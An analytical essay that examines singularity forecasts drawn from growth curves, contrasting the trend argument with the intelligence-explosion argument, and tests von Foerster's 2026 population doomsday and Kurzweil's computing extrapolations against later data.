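# Critiques of Singularity Forecasts Drawn from Exponential Trends: Modis, Huebner and Later Tests

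## What a singularity forecast extrapolates

A technological singularity is a predicted time when technical change becomes too fast or too deep for people to foresee what follows. In a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster technical progress and its apparent approach to "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) credits the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge with introducing the term in a 1983 opinion article. Vinge's 1993 essay and a 2005 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil then spread the term.

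Many singularity forecasts include a date, usually found by extrapolating a curve. The forecaster takes a series of past events or measurements that has been speeding up and extends it until the pace becomes explosive. Critics object to this extrapolation. Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with S-shaped curves, argues that growth of this kind reaches a limit. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who counted important innovations per head of world population, concluded that innovation had already slowed. Their objections may not apply to a quite different argument that is also called "the singularity".

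### Two claims with one name

The trend claim is that past acceleration will continue to an explosive point. Its evidence is historical, so a better reading of history can overturn it. The mechanism claim is that machines able to design better machines would set off a runaway process, because each improved machine is also a better designer. This claim is conditional, so it could be true even if technical progress had been flat for a century before somebody built the first such machine.

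The statistician I. J. Good gave the mechanism claim its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers date to 1965. He opened by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and defined it as one that far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but this hardly affects his argument, which doesn't depend on when the machine is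 built.

Chalmers put the same reasoning into premises. He used AI+ to mean artificial intelligence beyond the most intelligent human, and AI++ to mean intelligence as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++, so there will be AI++. Good's reasoning supports the second premise. If people design a machine that is better at design than they are, it can produce a machine better than any that people could produce, and therefore better than itself. Its successor can do the same. The premises don't include a growth curve, and Chalmers distrusted hardware curves as a guide to dates because he thought software was the main bottleneck.

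Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, combined a claim about a mechanism with a date based on a trend. He argued that greater-than-human intelligence would cause a runaway by speeding up progress, including progress in making still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". Computer hardware had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades, and largely on that basis he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open. If the singularity were not going to happen, he expected hardware performance to begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work behind it. The world would then have some very powerful machines but no intellectual runaway. Vinge noted that von Neumann had apparently been thinking of ordinary progress, whereas he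 himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* has since divided the mechanism claim into three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology and chip production respectively. The software loop has the shortest delays and would probably come first. The chip production loop, which needs new factories, would probably come last.

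Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), complained that people were conflating such ideas. He distinguished "accelerating change", which he associated with Kurzweil, from Good's "intelligence explosion" and Vinge's "event horizon", the view that nobody can predict a future shaped by minds smarter than their own. Modest versions of these ideas support one another, but strong versions contradict one another. For example, a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and on to 2099 assumes that the new designers leave the pace of design unchanged. The intelligence explosion claim denies that assumption.

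The vocabulary is looser still in the wider literature. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, collected nine meanings of the term:

- accelerating change, exponential or faster (Kurzweil);
- technology that speeds up the development of better technology;
- an intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky);
- the emergence of superintelligence, by whatever route;
- a prediction horizon, beyond which people cannot foresee events (Vinge);
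- a phase transition to new forms of organisation;
- a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection raises payoffs and instability together until a crisis comes;
- an inflexion point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down (Modis);
- infinite progress in a finite time, which few people, if any, find plausible.

Modis, though a critic of singularity forecasts, is on this list for his own view of the singularity. Yudkowsky had little patience with the inflexion-point definition because he thought it had no consequences.

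### Three growth laws

The trend claim is about the shape of a curve. Three shapes matter, and they differ in what happens to the percentage growth rate as the quantity grows. Here x is the quantity, x₀ is its starting value, x′ is its increase per year and r is its initial growth rate.

Exponential growth keeps the percentage rate constant:

x′ = r·x, which gives x(t) = x₀·e^(rt)

The doubling time is ln 2 / r, about 0.69 divided by the growth rate, and it never changes.

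Hyperbolic growth, in its simplest form, has a percentage rate that rises in proportion to x itself:

x′ = k·x², which gives x(t) = x₀ / (1 − rt), with r = k·x₀

At t = 1/r the denominator is zero and the formula gives an infinite value. This date is the finite-time singularity.

Logistic growth has a ceiling K, and the percentage rate falls towards zero as x approaches it:

x′ = g·x·(1 − x/K), which gives x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1)·e^(−gt))

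The yearly increase is greatest when x reaches K/2. Plotted against time the curve looks like a stretched S.

In the table, all three curves start at 1 and initially grow at 2% a year, compounded continuously. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 10, so its g must be 2.22% to match that initial rate.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic (ceiling 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
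| 5 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1.49 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5.00 | 2.13 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50.00 | 2.48 |
| 50 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.52 |
| 100 | 7.39 | none | 5.06 |
| 200 | 54.60 | none | 9.04 |

After ten years the highest and lowest values differ by less than 3%. Historians of technology can rarely measure progress that precisely, so in practice a short record is not enough to tell these curves apart. The hyperbola diverges first. The exponential and the logistic stay close much longer, with a gap of about 8% at year 50, but by year 200 the exponential is six times as high as the logistic. Modis and Kurzweil later disagreed about how early such a gap becomes visible.

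The hyperbola in the table is one case of a growth law that Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, write as x′ = k·x^(1+δ). Growth is exponential when δ = 0, but for any positive δ, x reaches infinity at a finite time, t = 1/(δr), where r is the initial growth rate. At an initial 2% a year, δ = 1 gives the 50 years of the table, δ = 0.5 gives 100 years and δ = 0.1 gives 500, so a small error in the exponent can shift the forecast date by centuries.

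### Why a hyperbola has a date and an exponential has none

Multiplying an exponential by a constant has the same effect as shifting it along the time axis, so no moment on the curve is special. A quantity growing at 2% a year doubles every 35 years, whether it starts from one or from a billion. At any moment, its absolute growth was slower in the past and will be faster in the future.

On an ordinary graph, an exponential curve appears to stay near the bottom and then shoot upward. Kurzweil calls the place where it begins to look explosive the "knee", but its position depends on where the graph ends. A curve that grows 2% a year reaches a tenth of the plot's height at about year 85 if the plot ends at year 200, and at about year 285 if it ends at year 400. The bend is always about 115 years before the right-hand edge, so a plot that ends at the present, or a little after it, will always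 show an explosion starting roughly within the lifetime of the person who drew it.

A hyperbola's formula contains the date on which the curve becomes infinite. The curve in the table first doubles after 25 years, then after another 12.5, then after 6.25. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 50 years. The "speed explosion" that Chalmers describes follows the same arithmetic. If computing speed doubles every two years of designers' working time, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the whole series takes four years. The hyperbola results from combining the doubling trend with the designers' own increasing speed. To reach infinity by a fixed date, doubling times must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. If the growth rate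 rises only in proportion to the logarithm of x, each doubling is quicker than the last, but x is still finite on every date.

Hardly anyone expects an actual infinity. Johansen and Sornette treat the singular date as a mathematical idealisation that marks an abrupt change of regime, and the formula must stop working some time before it. Francis Heylighen, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Socio-technological Singularity*, takes a similar view and cautions that different variables and data ranges may give different dates for infinity, or none.

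The computer scientist Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that many proponents of a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth. An exponential curve has no mathematical singularity, so the forecast date must come from something else, such as a threshold that the curve will cross, and the forecaster has to defend the choice of threshold.

### What a logarithmic scale does

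On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the exponential formula gives ln x = ln x₀ + rt, a straight line with slope r. A hyperbola still curves upward on such a plot. A logistic curve starts almost straight and then gradually flattens.

Johansen and Sornette looked for upward curvature on a logarithmic scale as the sign of growth faster than exponential. Principia Cybernetica Web gives a test for the simple hyperbola, in which 1/x plotted against time falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singular date. In the table, 1/x is 0.8 at year 10, 0.6 at year 20, 0.2 at year 40 and zero at year 50. For a logistic curve, ln(x/(K − x)) rises in a straight line, but drawing that line requires first choosing a value for K.

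Walsh points out that exponential growth in intelligence is only linear if intelligence is measured on a logarithmic scale. This matters little for transistors on a chip, because people can count them. But "complexity", "progress" and "intelligence" have no such natural unit, so whether their growth looks explosive may depend on the choice of scale. With hyperbolic growth, switching to a logarithmic scale doesn't change the date of the singularity, because the logarithm of x also goes to infinity at year 50.

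### Three ways to dispute the trend claim

A critic who believes that the trend has a ceiling can accept all of the forecaster's data and still disagree about what comes next. Early data give little indication of where the ceiling is. Raising the ceiling in the table from 10 to 100 increases the logistic value at year 50 by only 7%, from 2.52 to 2.70. So this critic needs either a long record that has already begun to bend below the exponential or an independent reason to expect a limit.

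The claim that the trend has already slowed does not depend on a ceiling or a forecast, so we can check it against the existing record. Doing so requires defining "slowed", because growth can slow by one measure and speed up by another. On the logistic curve in the table, the percentage growth rate falls from the first year, dropping from 2% to 1.7% by year 50, but the amount added each year rises until year 99, when it is nearly three times what it was at the start.

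The remaining critique is that the trend is an artefact of which events were counted. A list of important events can show acceleration even if the events occurred at a constant rate for ten thousand years. This happens if the compiler knows recent history best and an event's chance of being listed is inversely proportional to its age, so that an event 1,000 years old is a tenth as likely to appear as one 100 years old. The number of listed events per year then rises along a hyperbola, with its singularity at the date the list was compiled.

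The objection that a milestone list mainly reflects what its compilers remember also applies to critics of the singularity. Modis fitted his logistic curve to a list of milestones, and Kurzweil drew his exponential through milestones too. If the objection is right, such a list is no better as evidence that progress will level off than as evidence that it will speed up explosively.

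## The population singularity forecast for November 2026, and how the trend broke

World population data avoid the main weakness of a milestone list, which is that someone must judge which events are important enough to include. Figures for the distant past are rough, but they estimate the same quantity that a modern census measures. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot used such figures to forecast a singularity in a *Science* paper titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They wrote that if population went on growing as it had for two thousand years, it would approach infinity on that date.

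### The equation

Biologists often assume that crowding slows growth along a logistic curve, and von Foerster and his colleagues accepted that such a curve describes fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well. They thought people were different because people communicate. Flies compete with one another for food, whereas people form coalitions, and a large enough coalition is like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might therefore grow at a faster percentage rate. They wrote this as a power law, in which N is the population, t₀ is doomsday, and a, K and m are constants:

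N′ = a·N^(1+1/m), which gives N(t) = K / (t₀ − t)^m

This is the growth law that Johansen and Sornette later used, with δ = 1/m.

The three researchers collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s and fitted the constants by least squares, getting t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years, K = 1.79 × 10¹¹ and m = 0.990. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7%. The fraction 0.87 corresponds to mid-November, but a margin of 5.5 years is too wide to support an exact day. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains the choice of 13 November as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

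Because m is close to 1, each doubling takes about half the remaining time. The annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left, so it should have been 1.5% in 1960, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020.

Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote as if they were confident in the extrapolation. They calculated that Napoleon, using the evidence of his own time, could have predicted doomsday to within 30 years. In 1960 they had to extend the curve only 4% beyond their last observation. That figure is correct in calendar years, but this is a strange way to measure a hyperbola. Measured by growth, almost the whole curve lay outside the data, because the formula gives slightly fewer than five doublings between the year 0 and 1958 and infinitely many in the remaining 69 years.

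### The forecast against the count

The table compares the formula's value at the start of each year with rounded population figures. Our World in Data's *Population Growth* reports that the population reached five billion in 1987, and *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, from the German news agency dpa-AFX, gives the current United Nations estimate of about 8.3 billion.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
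|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years the forecast was too low. The mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to doomsday. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says population began to fall short of the formula around 1993. After the two curves crossed at about that time, the formula's figures rose far above the real population.

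The growth rate had peaked long before. Our World in Data puts the peak at 2.3% in 1963 and the present rate at 0.9%. World Bank data in *Population Growth for World*, a table from FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data service, show 2.12% in 1963 and 2.08% in 1970. The peak was therefore more of a plateau, which helps to explain why Johansen and Sornette dated it to 1970.

Growth stopped accelerating about thirty years before the population fell below the forecast curve. In 1963 the formula required a growth rate of only 1.55%, well below the actual rate. The population moved ahead of the forecast in the 1960s and early 1970s, and the forecast took about two decades to catch up. A comparison of headcounts in 1990 would therefore still have supported the doomsday equation, although the acceleration it described had ended a generation earlier.

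Later researchers disagreed about when the trend broke. *Models of the World human population growth* (2009) dates the break from the hyperbola to 1960. According to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), the divergence became evident from the late 1970s, and demographers then marginalized the equation. Yakovenko places the break after 2000. *Hominid evolution* (2010) still reported no clearly observable deviation, although the original formula then gave 10.9 billion people and the actual population was about 7 billion.

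Part of the explanation is that these authors did not all test the same curve. *Hominid evolution* used a later singular date, on the grounds that it better matched the long run of history. A later date lowers the recent part of the curve and can restore a good fit. Johansen and Sornette found a singularity at 2052, give or take ten years, and interpreted the peak in the growth rate as a rounding-off of the singularity and a sign that the transition to a new regime had begun. That may be right, but it makes the forecast hard to test, because a slowdown then counts as evidence for it.

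Yakovenko's refit also casts doubt on the claim that one curve covers two millennia. Using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, he finds that the fast hyperbola holds only from about 1700 to 2000, with a singular year of 2030. A slower curve describes the centuries before 1700, and the speed of growth roughly quadrupled at the change. To keep population from becoming infinite, he replaces the time remaining, t₀ − t, with √((t₀ − t)² + τ²), where τ is 32 years. This expression never reaches zero, so population peaks at the old singular date, at a predicted 8.23 billion, and then declines.

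The United Nations estimate is already above 8.23 billion. Yakovenko warns that his fit applies to World Bank figures, which are slightly lower. But his figure for 2023 was 8.062 billion, and at an increase of about 70 million a year, that series would also have passed 8.23 billion around the end of 2025. His date for the peak may still be right, although few demographers expect it so soon.

### Why growth slowed

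The demographic transition is the change from high birth and death rates to low ones. Death rates usually fall first, as food supplies, sanitation and medicine improve. Birth rates stay high for a time, so population grows quickly. Then families become smaller and growth slows. Much of the acceleration that von Foerster and his colleagues extrapolated came from the widening gap between births and deaths. It could not continue indefinitely, because a death rate cannot fall below zero.

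The average number of children per woman has fallen from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2, the demographer Frank Swiaczny told dpa-AFX. Population is still rising because the large generations born earlier are now having children, and because people live longer. Our World in Data counts 132 million births and 63 million deaths a year, an increase of 69 million.

The UN's current projections, published in 2024, show world population peaking in the mid-2080s. Its press release, *UN projects world population to peak within this century* (2024), puts the peak at around 10.3 billion. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect an earlier peak of about nine billion in 2056, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. They calculate that global fertility may already be 2.19 children per woman, just under the 2.20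 needed to keep the population stable, though they accept that the difference is within measurement error. They suggest that modern societies make large families expensive and make it easier to remain childless, but they call this explanation speculative.

Von Foerster and his colleagues wanted birth rates to fall. They proposed a control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", to hold population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. According to IBTimes UK, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. No world authority ever operated such a control, which the three researchers had expected to be extraordinarily difficult to establish. Their forecast was conditional on past growth continuing, so the fall in births did not contradict the mathematics, but it did show that continued growth was much less certain than it had seemed from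 two thousand years of data.

The curve had to fail before 2026 in any case. Its 14% growth rate for 2020 would have required every woman of childbearing age to have a baby more often than every two years, even if nobody died. Its 53% rate for 2025 would have required more than two births per woman per year. Yakovenko also argues that population cannot keep changing on timescales much shorter than a human life, so the hyperbola should bend once the time left before the singularity is comparable to a lifespan. In 1960 the singularity was 67 years away.

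Contemporaries objected to the forecast within five months, when Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961) discussed it in *Doomsday*, an exchange in *Science* that included the original three authors. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* reports demographers' complaints that the prediction was exotic, lacked a supporting model and had a "suspicious simplicity". The complaint about a missing model was only partly fair, since the 1960 paper did propose a role for coalitions, though this was little more than a suggestion. Economists later supplied a fuller account.

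### People, ideas and more people

Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) starts from the observation that once one person has an idea, everyone can use it. A population twice as large should have about twice as many new ideas, each of which benefits everyone.

Let A be the level of technology and N the population. With a fixed amount of land, output is A·N^α, where α is less than 1 because each extra worker adds less than the one before. Output per person is then A·N^(α−1). Kremer adds the assumption, usually credited to Thomas Malthus, that people turn any surplus into more children until income returns to subsistence. If output per person is constant, N^(1−α) must rise in proportion to A, so population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology in percentage terms. Finally, technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people who might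 have ideas:

A′/A = g·N, so N′/N = g·N/(1 − α)

The population growth rate is proportional to population, which is the simple hyperbola.

Kremer also had evidence that did not depend on fitting a curve to world population. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that began with more land and more people should have advanced further by the time European ships reconnected them. Their technological ranking around 1500 broadly follows that order. Four regions are a small sample, and they differed in much besides size. Still, the theory could have failed this test, and fitting a curve to world population cannot provide such a test.

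Yakovenko derives the same curve from a similar feedback. In his equations, population grows at a rate proportional to the achievements of civilisation, including knowledge and technology, and those achievements grow at a rate proportional to population. For the years after 1700, however, he identifies the achievements with fossil fuels. Atmospheric carbon dioxide rose almost linearly with population between 1700 and 2000, and he argues that fuel extraction and population growth drove each other. Hyperbolic growth could therefore be based on ideas or on coal and oil. These two kinds of growth could end for quite different reasons, and we cannot tell from the quality of the fit which one was at work.

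The demographic transition breaks the link in Kremer's model between surplus output and more children. As people grew richer they had smaller families, so better technology raised incomes instead of population. Kremer knew this, and extended his model so that population growth eventually falls at high incomes. The coming break did not show in the excellent fit because, for most of the period, extra output had led to more people. It was easier to see in the records of individual countries. By 1960 birth rates in Western Europe had already fallen far below their nineteenth-century levels, and demographers had described the pattern, but falling death rates elsewhere concealed it in the world total.

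The slowdown is also a reason to scrutinize forecasts that population will reach a ceiling. Modis later fitted a logistic curve to world population, and the demographic transition explains why growth would slow as such a curve predicts. But the hyperbola also had a plausible mechanism, and it failed when one part of that mechanism changed.

### Whether output and ideas can go on alone

A defender of the trend claim can reply that population was never the important variable. People can spend money on research whether or not they also spend it on raising children, so output and ideas might continue to accelerate after population levels off. Johansen and Sornette had found the same critical date for world output and population, 2052 give or take ten years.

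The most careful version of this extrapolation is David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Roodman studied gross world product, the total output of the world economy, using estimates that reach back to 10,000 BCE. He used a stochastic model, in which growth depends on the current size of the economy and on random shocks. A shock has lasting effects in this model because a bad century leaves a smaller economy from which the next one must grow, whereas an ordinary curve fit treats such departures as errors around one smooth path. Roodman fitted the model to the historical data and calculated the range of dates on which future paths would reach infinity, with a median of 2047.

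Roodman did not believe that output would become infinite in 2047. An economy needs natural resources, which are finite, and he thought the model was too simple to take literally. He also found that recent growth had been slower than the model predicted. World output grew by roughly 5% a year in the 1960s and 3% in the 2010s, whereas hyperbolic growth requires the rate to keep rising. He took the exercise as a reason to consider the long-run path unstable and to take the possibility of explosive growth seriously. This conclusion is much weaker than a forecast, but the randomness in his model does not solve the problem that made von Foerster's forecast fail. The model's probabilities assume that the relationship between size and growth stays the same, and that relationship changed soon after 1960.

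Research also cannot expand indefinitely if population does not. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price, in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), estimated that the numbers of scientists and scientific papers had doubled every 10 to 15 years for about three centuries, a 100,000-fold increase. He noted that another hundredfold increase would produce two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. At one doubling every 15 years, that would take about a century. Price concluded that exponential growth in science must give way to something like a logistic curve, and that the limit was less than a century away.

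Like the biological objection to the doomsday equation, Price's argument rests on a fact outside the data, that scientists cannot outnumber people, so it does not depend on finding a bend in the curve. Its weakness is that it gives only a latest date for the slowdown, around the early 2060s, and growth could slow at any point before then. A limit on the number of scientists also does not necessarily limit ideas, since each scientist might become more productive. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the same 15-year doubling period for scientific discovery but suggests that better communication is shortening it, and argues that information and innovation do not face the limits that apply to finite resources.

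The essayist Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that the slowdown in population growth cancelled the singularity because technological progress depended on a growing supply of people. Industry had partly compensated by replacing workers with machines, but it still needed people to do the research. AI might remove that constraint by allowing money to buy researchers directly. Rising output would then fund more research, which would raise output further, and Price's limit would not apply because the new researchers would not be people. In the text of the essay carried by SSC Podcast (2019), Alexander calls the argument "very speculative" and credits most of its good ideas to a conversation with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. The argument depends on whether AI can do the work of researchers, which cannot be determined from past population data.

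## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, 1999 to 2005

World population growth stopped accelerating as people grew richer and had fewer children. Kurzweil's forecast doesn't depend on the birth rate because it relies on technology speeding up technology. He set out this "law of accelerating returns" in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), a best-seller that revived a languishing debate about machine intelligence, according to *Kurzweil's law* (2001). His essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) added equations, and *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) gave the fullest version.

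Kurzweil doesn't expect an actual infinity, so his date marks a threshold he had to choose. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), he compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past from outside.

### Each advance supplies tools for the next

Kurzweil bases the law on positive feedback. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, then used those computers to design better ones. He sees the same process in biology, where DNA gave evolution a way to record successful designs and build on them. He adds that more useful technology attracts more money, which further speeds its development.

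Kurzweil turned this into a small model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power:

V = c₁·W and W′ = c₂·V, so W′ = c₁·c₂·W

This is exponential growth. He then lets spending on computers, N, grow exponentially too, at a rate a:

W′ = c₂·N·V, so W′/W = k·e^(at)

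Now the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. The solution he printed is wrong, because it simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², and the percentage growth rate of that expression increases only linearly. The correct solution is a double exponential, so his conclusion still holds.

The most important assumption is W′ = c₂·V, which means that doubling computer power (V) doubles the rate at which knowledge (W) grows, however much people already know. If discoveries instead become harder in proportion to existing knowledge, so that W′ = c₂·V/W, the same feedback produces only linear growth under constant spending. Kurzweil did not measure which version is right, though economists later tried to.

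### A succession of S-curves

Kurzweil agrees with his critics that a single technology follows an S-curve, levelling off as engineers exhaust its potential. But he argues that a new technology then replaces it, with a steeper and higher S-curve. A chart of internet backbone speeds in the 2005 book shows each burst of growth flattening before the next begins.

Kurzweil also gives a reason to expect a replacement technology to arrive in time. As a technology matures, research money moves to possible successors, and one of them is usually already working in some niche. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller. By about 1960 transistors had a strong market in portable radios, and they replaced vacuum tubes in computers.

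A succession of S-curves does not have to add up to an exponential. If each technology has a ceiling ten times as high as the last, and a new one arrives every ten years, overall growth is roughly exponential. If the wait lengthens, or the ceilings rise by smaller factors, growth slows even though every technology has a successor. Kurzweil's evidence on computing consisted of four transitions, from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. He expected the integrated circuit to reach its limit before 2020 and three-dimensional molecular computing to follow.

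### Calculations per second for $1,000

The best evidence for the law is a chart of 49 calculators and computers, beginning with the machines used in the 1890 United States census. Kurzweil plotted the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. This measure is broader than Moore's law, which counts only the transistors on a chip, because it also includes improvements in computer design and covers machines that had no transistors.

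Kurzweil expected a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but the line curved upward. By his account, performance per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. He fitted this formula:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The values and doubling times below follow from it.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time (years) |
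|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 |
| 2025 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9 |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.7 |

The record up to 2000 is impressive. The price of computing fell through two world wars and the Depression, across five different technologies. Independent work also supports the fast pace at the end of the century. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reports an estimate of a tenfold improvement every four years in the 1980s and 1990s, or a doubling every 1.2 years.

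The later rows depend on the acceleration continuing and on a change in what counts as a calculation. From 2000 onward, Kurzweil assumed the simple operations of a neural network, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than a conventional processor's. He estimated that this change made a difference of about six years.

### From computing power to 2029 and 2045

To turn the chart into a date for human-level AI, Kurzweil needed to estimate how much computing a brain does, so he scaled up from studies of small regions. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec had estimated that reproducing the retina's image processing takes a billion instructions per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that part of the retina, which gives roughly 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. A simulation of how people locate sounds also led to about 10¹⁴, and a simulation of the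 cerebellum led to 10¹⁵. Kurzweil adopted 10¹⁶ to be cautious. Simulating every neuron in detail would take about 10¹⁹, but he thought this unnecessary unless someone wanted to copy a particular person's mind.

Kurzweil's chart showed $1,000 buying 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2025. He moved the date up to about 2020 because specialised chips could do repetitive calculations far more cheaply, and because most of the computing power connected to the internet sat idle. He then allowed about a decade for the software, which he expected researchers to develop largely by studying the brain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reports his resulting forecast that by 2029 a machine will be able to pass a Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation.

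Kurzweil extrapolated the hardware date, but the decade he allowed for software is a judgement about how quickly scientists will understand the brain. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen later criticised that judgement.

The calculation for 2045 has more parts:

| Step | Kurzweil's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 in the mid-2040s | 10²⁶ | Extrapolation |
| World spending on computing per year | $10¹² | Assumed growth from $10¹¹ |
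| Capacity of all human brains | 10²⁶ (10¹⁰ people × 10¹⁶) | Estimate |
| Machine capacity added in a year, relative to all human brains | 10⁹ | Result |

Once $1,000 buys the computing capacity of all human brains, a trillion dollars spent on new computers in one year would buy a billion times that capacity. Kurzweil called this a profound and disruptive transformation and dated the singularity to that point. He had calculated that new machines would match humanity's total capacity in the early 2030s, but he did not think that was enough for a singularity. The computing data provide no basis for choosing a factor of a billion over a factor of one or a thousand.

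Kurzweil argued that errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power would hardly matter. He wrote that if the brain needed a thousand times more computing than he thought, the singularity would be delayed by only about eight years, and that an error of a factor of a billion would delay it by about 21. These figures require doubling times to fall below a year. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings and a factor of a billion is about thirty, so at two years per doubling the delays would be about 20 and 60 years.

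The book's figures require an even sharper acceleration than the 2001 formula. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second, or perhaps 10²⁰ with specialised chips and borrowed internet capacity. By the mid-2040s it buys 10²⁶. Growth from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes thirty doublings in about thirteen years, or one every five months, while growth from 10²⁰ takes one every eight months. In another passage, $1,000 of computing overtakes all human brains by 2050, a few years after the mid-2040s date.

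### The 2024 restatement and the price record

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his dates of 2029 for artificial general intelligence and 2045 for the singularity, according to a review on the legal news site JD Supra. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the intelligence they have created.

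His description of the chart had changed, however. In an interview with the radio programme Science Friday, he called it "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". It ran from 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 to 135 billion for the latest machine. In another interview, Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, the chart ends in 2023 and the increase is 20 quadrillionfold, which agrees with those two values. That is about 54 doublings in 84 years, or one every 1.55 years.

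A straight line means a constant doubling time, so it contradicts the double exponential of 2001, on which the 2045 date depends. If the line continued at the same pace, $1,000 would buy 2.5 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second in 2045, about forty million times less than the 10²⁶ in Kurzweil's calculation, and it would not buy 10²⁶ until about 2084. Higher spending could not plausibly close that gap. Better software might, because the same work would require less hardware, but Kurzweil didn't include software gains in the calculation.

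Independent data also show no further acceleration. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, measured the arithmetic speed per dollar of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems. Its *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* finds that this measure doubled every 2.46 years across all models and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. The data cover 470 models released between 2006 and 2021, according to the computing vendor Hyperbolic. In a later analysis of AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI puts the doubling time at 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. That analysis found almost no progress until mid-2024, then a rapid gain as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over.

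Results depend partly on numerical precision. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers to compare old and new hardware fairly, but this leaves out much of the speed that newer chips gain by using less precise numbers. Epoch AI's later series adjusts for precision by counting an operation on 8-bit numbers as eight bit-operations. Its average for late 2025 is 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar. At 8 bits, that is about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000, nearly sixty times less than the 10¹⁶ that Kurzweil expected in 2025. The comparison favours Kurzweil because it uses the chips' theoretical peak speed, excludes the cost of the rest of the computer, and covers the kind of specialised hardware that he thought would bring the date forward.

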